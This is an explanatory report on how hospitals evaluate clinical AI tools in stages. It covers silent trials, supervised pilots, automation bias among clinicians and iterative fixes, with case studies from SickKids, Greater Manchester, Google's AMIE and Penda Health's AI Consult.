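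The background rate then made the signal hard to interpret. By July 1999 doctors and parents had reported 15 cases from about 1.5 million doses. The CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose. But doctors do not report every case, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination. A study at Kaiser Permanente in northern California found a rate 5.7 times as high in that week, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50, and early data from Minnesota also suggested a higher rate. Although none of this was conclusive, the CDC advised doctors to postpone the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

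The vaccine's harm was easier to detect because it was concentrated in the two weeks after the first dose, when the risk of intussusception rose 20- to 30-fold. Between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 infants have an intussusception in their first year even without the vaccine, so over the whole year the vaccine raised the risk by perhaps 20% to 60%, which would take a very large study to detect. Hospitals can use the same method for AI tools by counting harms only in the hours or days when a bad output could plausibly have caused them.

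The next manufacturer, Merck, had to test for the problem before it could sell its own vaccine, RotaTeq. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, which enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries and took four years. Staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose, and more than 99.9% of infants completed the safety follow-up. This brought both the share reviewed and the detection rate close to 100%. A committee saw each confirmed case as it arrived and could recommend stopping the trial. In simulations, this design had at least an 85% chance of stopping a trial of a vaccine with RotaShield's risk.

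*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports that, within 42 days of a dose, intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, occurred in six of 34,035 vaccinated infants and five of 34,003 given a placebo. The estimated relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so one of the largest vaccine trials ever run before licensing could not rule out a fivefold increase. The planners had expected only about eight cases in the first 60,000 infants, and they designed the trial to rule out a tenfold increase.

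A later study of more than 1.2 million recipients of the newer vaccines did find a small risk: 1 to 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants after the first dose, according to *Have the current rotavirus vaccines been associated with intussusception?* At that rate, Merck's 34,035 vaccinated infants would have included about half an extra case. The CDC now puts the risk at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000, and health authorities still recommend the vaccines because rotavirus itself is much more dangerous.

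The trials of ROTAVAC, India's own rotavirus vaccine, were too small to assess intussusception, so researchers used the rollout as the safety study, tracking cases while the public health system introduced the vaccine in three states. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* found no increase in the 21 days after any dose.

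## Silent trials: running the tool before anyone acts on it

In a silent trial, which radiologists usually call shadow mode, a hospital can learn a good deal about an AI tool without exposing anyone to its advice. Merck, by contrast, had to give its rotavirus vaccine to more than 34,000 infants to find out whether it harmed them.

The trial starts when engineers connect the tool to the hospital's live systems, so it receives each patient's data at the same time and in the same state as it would in real use. The tool produces its output when a clinician would have seen it, but the system stores it where the care team can't see it. Staff treat the patient as usual. The outcome becomes known within days for a blood culture and perhaps months for a cancer. Analysts then compare the stored outputs with the outcomes, first for all patients and then by subgroup and over time.

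*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. The model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. No clinician saw the predictions, and the researchers compared them with the actual stays month by month. There were about 175 admissions a month, enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one. If the true accuracy were 80%, chance alone could move a monthly figure by about six percentage points either way.

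### Faults that a silent trial exposes

A silent trial can reveal some faults before patient outcomes are known. Developers usually test a model on old records, which are complete by the time developers use them. In live use, a blood result may come back two hours after the model has made its prediction, or not at all. Such gaps are easy to spot, and so are wrong units. Laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in one of two units that differ by a factor of 88. A model that expects the smaller numbers and receives the larger ones would treat almost every patient as having kidney failure, which would be obvious from a chart of the first day's outputs.

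Other faults appear only when analysts have the outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the event. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites work by Chi and colleagues in which calibration worsened while the model's ability to rank patients by risk stayed fairly stable, so analysts have to check the two separately. The same review describes drift that Subasri and colleagues linked to changes in laboratory tests and in where patients were admitted from. Kore and colleagues found clinically meaningful drift in the data with no obvious change in overall performance. A team that tracks only one accuracy figure can therefore miss drift, so it should also watch the incoming data.

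Hospitals can also use a silent trial to count the alerts a tool would raise. Manufacturers don't normally provide false alarm rates for a given hospital, because the rates depend on how common each abnormality is among its patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024). The college recommends running tools in shadow mode as a standard step in deployment.

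Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, report a silent trial of an AI tool across seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The tool looks for 124 abnormalities on chest X-rays, and the hospitals had to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the radiologists' queue. The team, which included staff from the tool's vendor, compared three options for detecting cancer.

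| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Share of known cancers flagged | X-rays flagged, out of 13,802 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 1,490 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 2,987 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 5,234 |

The clinicians settled on 32. The team estimated that using all 41 would have caught about two more cancers among the 13,802 X-rays and put another 2,247 X-rays in the priority queue.

### Cheap outputs and expensive answers

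The Manchester hospitals collected those 13,802 X-rays in two months, without having to recruit patients or wait for someone to approve each output before they could safely continue. If nobody found a failure in that many uses, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 4,600, a much lower limit than a pilot of a few hundred patients could establish.

But the rule applies only if someone would have noticed a failure, and Bramley and colleagues did not check the 13,802 X-rays one by one. They assumed that 1% showed a detectable cancer, based on earlier studies and audits. They measured the share of cancers flagged, 95.9%, on a separate set of old X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. That set excluded cancers for which the original report had described no abnormality, so the figure does not cover the patients whom a second look might have helped most. The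 team also chose the tool's settings using the same data it used to measure performance, and it acknowledges that the results may not hold elsewhere.

A silent trial takes little work overall only when the hospital already records the outcome, such as length of stay or death. Otherwise someone has to establish what was wrong with each patient. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests reviewing a sample of cases for each abnormality and adding a local set with extra positive cases. A silent trial also includes only the cases that arrive while it is running. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for stress tests on deliberately difficult inputs, such as images severely distorted by metal, before the tool moves to the next stage.

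### The hydronephrosis model at SickKids

A silent trial at The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto caught a complete failure. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model meant to predict from early ultrasound images which infants with hydronephrosis would need surgery. In this condition, urine drains poorly and one or both kidneys swell. Some cases resolve without treatment, while others need surgery to relieve an obstruction. Doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and may add tests that involve radiation, needles and catheters.

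The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and tested the model on a random fifth of them. Its AUROC was 0.90, which means it would give a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher risk than a randomly chosen unobstructed one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The silent trial began in August 2020. A separate research team ran the model on images from clinic visits, and the doctors treating the children could not see its predictions. On 523 new scans, the model scored 0.50. At the threshold the team had chosen, it classified every kidney as obstructed. It therefore missed no obstructed kidneys, so checking only for missed cases would not have revealed the failure.

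The team suspected three differences in the new data. The patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. Giving the model each child's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to 0.84 without any new training data.

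The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of scans and tested it on 711 more in a second silent trial. Except in the third row, the table describes the version that uses only images.

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
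| First silent trial, images saved as JPEGs | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The second trial was essential because the team had developed its repair on the first set of scans and needed scans from new patients to test whether it worked. The repair worked, but the model still raised many false alarms. Only about one in five of the roughly 380 scans it flagged showed a kidney that needed surgery.

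The subgroup results are less certain than they look. Kwong and colleagues report that the final model caught every obstructed kidney in girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but the second trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. Even if those scans were independent, a model that missed 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. Only one obstructed scan came from a child with hydronephrosis on both sides. The 711 scans also came from only 202 children, and the analysis treated repeat scans of the same child as independent.

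A closely watched pilot would probably have caught this fault too, because doctors would soon have become suspicious of a tool that predicted surgery for every baby. But some families would have received false alarms first. The silent period also gave the team time to ask families about using AI in their child's care. Of the 44 who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported it. Those who didn't worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

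### The campaign to make silent trials routine

Melissa McCradden, who worked on the SickKids trial, now leads the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group developing guidance for silent trials. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), she said she was surprised to learn that silent trials were not common practice. Her main argument for them is that a hospital can test a tool on its own systems and data before changing how it operates. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, she calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" because many models fail at that stage, and discarding them early lets people put more effort into those that work. She says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

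Members of the group have also reviewed how researchers run these trials, in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Lana Tikhomirov, McCradden and others, *Nature Health*, 2026). According to the preprint, a search of three databases for papers from 2015 to 2025 found 891 articles, of which 75 qualified. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical scores, such as AUROC or the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the tool's outputs against what clinicians found in the patients, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The papers also included less about how people would use the tool and what patients and staff thought of it. Seventy-five papers is very few compared with the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, although hospitals probably run many silent trials that they never publish.

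CANAIRI wants to broaden silent trials, which it prefers to call "translational trials". *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the silent period to choose alert thresholds, test how the tool fits into staff routines and check whether it works fairly for local patients. CANAIRI expects to finish its guidelines in mid-2027, according to *Bridging Healthcare Gaps with AI*, paid content supplied by Adelaide University to The Chronicle of Higher Education.

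Requiring silent trials would be harder on some hospitals than others. Kwong and colleagues list what a silent trial needs, including enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a senior clinician who can secure funding. A small hospital may have none of these. There is also little direct evidence that silent trials improve patients' outcomes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found no prospective interventional trials among its 18 studies, and it calls for research that tests whether staged deployment benefits patients. Much of the published case for silent trials comes from McCradden and her collaborators, who believe in the method. The case is still good when the hospital already records the outcome, because the trial then costs little and can catch a failure as complete as the one at SickKids.

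### What silence hides

Because nobody acts on the output during a silent trial, the trial can't show how people would misuse the tool or rely on it too much. It also can't show harm from acting on the output, such as an operation that a child didn't need. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a silent trial supports claims about how a tool behaves locally, in real time, before clinicians have unrestricted use of it, but can't by itself establish how clinicians and the tool will affect each other in routine care. SickKids could therefore claim that its model caught 99% of obstructed kidneys in new patients, but not that doctors who used it would operate sooner or order fewer invasive tests.

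Ordinary care also affects the outcomes used to judge a silent tool. Suppose the tool predicts that a patient will develop sepsis, and a nurse independently notices the same signs and gets the patient treated in time. The prediction looks like a false alarm. At SickKids, the outcome was whether the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. A model can score well by predicting what surgeons do, even when they operate unnecessarily. But in silent data, at least the tool's own warnings have not changed the outcomes. Once warnings start to change outcomes, even a successful model can appear to get worse, according to work by Kim and colleagues that *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites.

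Silent trials work less well for tools that recommend treatment. Waiting will show whether a patient developed sepsis, but not what would have happened on a drug the patient never received. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's choices with doctors' choices for 493 hospital admissions. The model's choices followed a set of rules for good antibiotic use more often than the doctors' did. The researchers rightly warn that this is not evidence of patient safety or clinical superiority. They call their study "shadow-mode", but it used old records, so it would not count as a silent trial in this report.

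### When a silent output suggests that a patient is in danger

Suppose the tool marks a lung mass on an X-ray that a radiologist has reported as normal. The hospital now has a possible cancer warning that it has promised not to show anyone. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent false positives in Manchester may have been undiagnosed cancers. The team had anonymised the data before analysing them, so the analysts could not identify the patients.

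There are good reasons not to pass on every warning. Nobody yet knows whether the tool is reliable at that hospital, which is why the trial is needed. At the setting the Manchester clinicians chose, radiologists would have to read about 23 flagged X-rays to find one cancer, and some of the other 22 patients might have unnecessary scans. Telling staff would also change patients' care, which should stay the same during the trial. Patients may not want the information either. In *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, several doctors said that AI might find unexpected risks in heart tracings, which raises questions about the duty to disclose and the patient's right not to know. They were discussing tools in general, but the same conflict arises in a silent trial.

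Still, it is hard to defend leaving a probable cancer unreported to keep the comparison clean. A reasonable compromise is to have a clinician outside the care team review the most serious disagreements and alert the treating doctor if the original image supports the warning. The doctor would then be acting on a colleague's reading, and analysts could mark the few patients whose care had changed. This arrangement suits slow diseases such as cancer. A sepsis warning may be useless by the next morning, so someone would have to watch the output day and night, which would make the trial expensive.

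The hospital should settle the question before the trial starts, when it can still decide whether to keep a way of identifying patients. Not every trial needs an ethics board to review that decision. The Manchester trial ran as a service evaluation and did not need formal ethical approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* states that silent trials under US rules are expected to go before an ethics board, usually by an expedited route.

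## The first patients: live use under close human review

After a silent trial, the hospital lets someone act on the tool's output for the first time. It starts with a pilot cohort, and people check the output closely. Fosset and colleagues give the example of an antibiotic-dosing tool piloted in a single clinical unit.

The planners first choose the patients, usually leaving out groups for whom the tool is untested. They then decide who sees the output and when. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis may find it easier to reject the tool's answer than one who sees that answer first. Someone also needs the authority to override the tool or switch it off, and staff have to know who that is. Finally, the hospital has to log each output before anyone edits it. If it keeps only the final version, reviewers can't tell whether the tool's draft was right or a doctor corrected it.

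DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that an international group of experts agreed on in 2022, covers this stage. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its checklist of 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Researchers should report the tool's version, how they trained its users, how staff reached each final decision and how often people used the tool as planned. They should also report when and why users disagreed with it, any software changes during the study, and the rate and apparent cause of significant errors. The guideline treats both clinicians and patients as study participants, because a user's experience can affect how well the tool works. A comparison group is optional, since studies this small can rarely show whether care improved.

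The DECIDE-AI checklist sets out what researchers should report, not what they should do. A team that never examined how users changed with practice can satisfy the item on this by saying so and giving a reason. The checklist omits users' trust in the tool because there is no accepted way to measure it. It covers how a team found errors, but not the share of errors that reviewers caught.

### Protecting patients and measuring the tool

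The person checking the output must stop bad outputs from harming patients and help the hospital learn how often the tool produces them. These jobs conflict because when a reviewer corrects a wrong dose, the patient's outcome looks the same as if the tool had been right. Outcomes in a supervised pilot therefore measure the tool and the reviewer together. If the tool makes a serious error in one use in 50 and reviewers catch 90% of them, one patient in 500 is harmed, and there is only about a 40% chance that anyone is harmed in a pilot of 250 patients. If the hospital later removes the reviewer, the rate of harm rises to one patient in 50.

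Measuring the tool itself requires counting errors before they are corrected, which takes time. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used note-writing software for 7,545 notes. Evaluators formally checked 356 of these (4.7%) for bias and for material that the software had wrongly included, left out or made up. They also rated how much harm each error could have caused if nobody had corrected it, which is a sensible way to count errors that the review made harmless. But if none of the 356 notes contained a particular kind of error, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.8%, not the 0.04% obtained by mistakenly treating all 7,545 notes as the sample.

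Reviewers trying to protect patients also step in early. If a doctor stops a chatbot at the first worrying question, nobody learns whether it would have given dangerous advice or corrected itself.

### AMIE at a Boston clinic

The study of AMIE, Google's conversational system, is a good example of a cautious first live stage. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center ran the study at the hospital's primary care practice between April and November 2025. AMIE took a history and offered possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the appointment. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment,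 but the researchers showed it to neither patients nor clinicians, so this part was effectively a silent trial.

One of seven internal medicine physicians watched each conversation live on a shared screen. They had instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm
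- a request from the patient to stop

After every conversation the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

The team paused after the first ten patients while hospital staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts. The stated purpose was to check that the supervision worked, which ten conversations can reasonably show. They can reveal very little about AMIE's safety, because ten uses without a failure leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

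The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations but spoke up in three. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had told a patient that a past operation was still to come.

Brodeur and colleagues consider 100 patients adequate for judging safety and feasibility. That is fair for feasibility but less so for safety. Even with no safety stops in 100 conversations, the upper bound on the rate of such stops is still 3%. Conversations that could harm someone may be more common than stops, and if supervisors recognised only half of the dangerous ones, the bound would be 6%. The team also switched the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations, because the system had become slow. Each version was therefore used in only about 50 conversations,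 which gives a bound of about 6% even with perfect supervisors.

Supervisors could not have recognised some errors at the time. Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases. The other ten lists had omitted it. AMIE was not necessarily at fault, because it could not examine patients or read their records. All ten patients went on to see a clinician, and the omissions would have mattered much more if they had not.

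The clinicians were meant to provide a second check by reading the transcript, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the clinician had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit.

### How often clinicians miss wrong advice

A study in which supervisors stopped no conversations is reassuring only if they would have noticed a dangerous one. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. If supervisors detect only one third of failures, 100 uses without a detected failure would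 leave an upper bound of 9% on the failure rate.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the altered three by about 28 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only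 around 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined how physicians responded to errors that a language model made on its own. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the model's answers with cited sources and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31. Physicians abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the wrong one, compared with two of the 25 where they saw no such support.

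The counts published by Chanda and colleagues also imply that in another 44 decisions both the physician and the model were wrong at first, and none of these ended with the right answer. About a third of the 92 decisions in which the model was wrong therefore ended correctly. This is not exactly a detection rate, since a physician can reject the model's answer and still choose another wrong one, but it shows why a reviewer's own knowledge matters. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 228 physicians, participants without AI advice chose the optimal treatment for complex cases only 47.1% of the time. Reviewers like these would often have no better answer than the tool's.

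*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When nine primary care physicians revised their plans for 200 scenarios after seeing AI recommendations, 25.5% of the plans moved up a quality tier and 3% moved down. This is compatible with the planted-error trials, because users can miss most of a tool's errors and still do better with it than without it if the tool is seldom wrong. That is a good reason to use the tool, but it doesn't mean that reviewers reliably catch rare failures.

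*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in live care, tested whether doctors simply copied a chatbot's assessments. An analysis of clinical notes was barely better than chance at identifying which doctors had received the chatbot's help. This is some evidence that they did not simply copy it, but an overall comparison could easily miss a few patients whose doctors accepted bad advice.

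Detection also depends on the task. The review *For the record* cites a study in which human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can often tell when a note is wrong. Omissions are harder to spot, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. A hospital therefore can't apply one tool's detection rate to another.

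### Why attention may fall

Reviewers may become less careful as a tool proves reliable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

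These figures don't measure how much the ten correct suggestions contributed. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 12 times in 40, so reviewers of real tools see far longer runs of good answers. A doctor who checks 20 outputs a day from a tool that fails seriously once in 1,000 uses will meet a serious failure about once in 50 working days. Understandably, the doctor may spend less time on each check. The doctor also gets little feedback, because an error that nobody notices looks like another correct output.

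This makes a pilot's correction log hard to interpret. If reviewers correct 20 outputs per 1,000 in the first month and 10 per 1,000 in the third, the tool may have improved, or the reviewers may be catching half as many of its errors. To find out, a second person can independently review a sample of the same outputs. If the second reviewer finds 10 serious errors and the first had caught 6 of them, the first reviewer's detection rate is about 60%. That estimate will be too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

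Hiding the tool's least reliable outputs may not prevent every error, because clinicians can also react to the absence of advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians. When the researchers withheld inaccurate predictions, unnecessary treatment fell back to the level seen without AI, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed it. The increase in missed treatment appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice before.

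### Why a pilot can look safer than later use

Pilot participants are seldom typical patients. To take part at the Boston clinic, patients needed a single complaint, English as their main language, an account on the patient portal and a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help with mental health, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 100 patients completed a conversation with AMIE. People over 60 accounted for more than half of all the visits, while only 39% of the participants analysed said they were 50 or older.

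Some of these exclusions would be hard to maintain in general use. During the conversation, two of the 114 people who began the study turned out to have a concern that should have excluded them, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. The reason for the visit in their records did not match what they wanted to discuss. AMIE never had to send a participant to emergency care, so its ability to do so with real patients remains untested.

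Clinicians who join a pilot are often those most interested in the tool, and they may get extra training and more time per patient. A physician watched over each of AMIE's patients, which no clinic could afford for every visit. The patients also knew someone was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

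Small differences like these can multiply each other's effects. Suppose a tool fails seriously in one in 100 complex cases and one in 2,000 simple ones. In the pilot, 5% of cases are complex and reviewers catch 80% of the failures. In general use, 30% are complex and hurried reviewers catch 40% of the failures. Uncaught failures would rise tenfold, from about one in 5,100 uses to one in 500, with no change to the software.

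A pilot can also make a tool look worse than it will later. New users make beginners' mistakes, and a hospital may still be fixing logins and slow connections. Some of these early problems disappear with practice.

### What a small cohort can show

A small live stage is best at revealing frequent problems that people can see immediately. The clearest example comes from Thailand, where Google's deep learning system examined photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in which specialists also checked every image, reported that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease.

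Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics to learn how local conditions affected the system and the nurses' work. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists poor lighting, limited internet connections and disrupted routines among the problems in Thailand, and reports that the system rejected 8% to 39% of images for poor quality. A system that rejected 39% of photographs and read 95% of the rest correctly would give a correct reading for only 58% of all photographs, but a test on only usable photographs would show 95% accuracy.

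A small number of patients is enough to reveal a problem like that. Even if the system rejects only 8% of photographs, there is a 92% chance that it will reject at least one of the first 30. The system reports each rejection, so no reviewer has to detect it. A silent trial could also count rejected photographs, but it could not show how a rejection disrupts a clinic's day, because nurses would not yet depend on the result. Likewise, 60 surveys in Boston were enough to show that clinicians often had no chance to read AMIE's transcripts.

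Detecting errors that a reviewer has to notice requires more patients. If reviewers catch only a third of serious errors, the tool must make them in about 3% of uses for a cohort of 300 to have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. Harms that take months to appear, such as a delayed cancer diagnosis, may not show up during the pilot. The cohort also provides little evidence about small groups within it. At SickKids, for example, there were only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls.

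## Changing the tool between stages, and what that does to the evidence

When a pilot exposes a problem, the team usually tries to fix it before giving the tool to more people. It reproduces the failure from the logged input and output, then works out whether the cause was the model, the prompt (the model's standing instructions), the incoming data, the screen design or staff training. Ideally, the team changes only that part, so that it can tell what made the difference. After retesting, it releases the new version and monitors it for further failures.

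*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes one such fix to Hyperscribe, a note-writing agent from the American company Canvas Medical. A clinician complained that when a patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems, the note recorded them as her own. The developers traced the error to a prompt that was vague about who was speaking, and rewrote it to distinguish patient, clinician and family. They also switched to a speech-recognition service better at telling voices apart. Complaints of this kind fell to two, but because the team made both changes, it is unclear which one worked.

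Many faults lie outside the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) lists several such faults in AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi.

| Where the fault lay | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Too many alerts about details missing from patients' histories | A more lenient threshold |
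| Program logic | Acknowledging one alert could set off another | Acknowledgements no longer triggered a check |
| Screen | Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | A green tick when the tool had no concerns |
| Speed | Replies slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once | New code, with replies in under three seconds on average |
| Staff habits | Some clinicians wrote up visits after patients had collected their medicine | Coaching to write notes during the visit |

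### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. It used a language model to give feedback when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could score.

An outside panel later reached a different result. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the first version was still in use. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases is about 1 in 3,000, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. The two sets of reviewers may have defined harm differently,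 or the tool may have changed between the reviews. The panel's results appeared in March 2026, long after Penda had decided to proceed based on its own audit.

The second version, released in January 2025, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and checked the notes automatically whenever a clinician moved on from an important field. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell offered optional advice. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could then ignore the advice. The first audit was of limited use because the new version gave unrequested advice during every visit.

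From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so the team could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. During a February induction period, clinicians got used to the tool while the team adjusted prompts and thresholds. Staff who sat in on visits discovered the slow replies, which had not appeared in earlier testing.

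At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts were barely acting on them. In March, Penda began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

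To measure errors, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The study's headline figure is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. The last column of the table below gives the number needed to treat, which here means the number of visits with the tool for each error avoided.

| Type of error | Reduction during induction | Reduction in the main period | Number needed to treat, main period |
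|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, credit active deployment for much of the improvement. That is plausible, but the software had also become faster and the clinicians had a month's more practice. The difference between the periods is also not very certain, since, judging by the published intervals, chance alone would produce a gap this large in treatment errors about 7% of the time. The randomised comparison is good evidence that the whole package reduced errors, but it can't show how much each part contributed.

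The fall in unresolved alerts calls for some caution because the tool itself classifies alerts as resolved. Clinicians who know that managers are tracking their alerts may learn to write notes that clear them. Notes in the group with the tool did become longer, and the physician raters saw only the notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping. Still, the alerts were associated with errors found by the raters, who identified diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis, compared with 20.5% of those that ended with a green tick.

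The study did not show that patients recovered better with the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, seven of them about patients in the group with the tool. Reviewers found no case in which its advice had caused harm, but safety reporting depends on someone noticing a harm and reporting it. One patient died in each group. The patient who died in the group with the tool was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, seen early in the induction period. AI Consult had produced red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts were not reliably visible at that point, and nobody knows whether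 the clinician saw these. A team that plans to finish a tool during live use should at least confirm beforehand that its most serious warnings appear on the screen.

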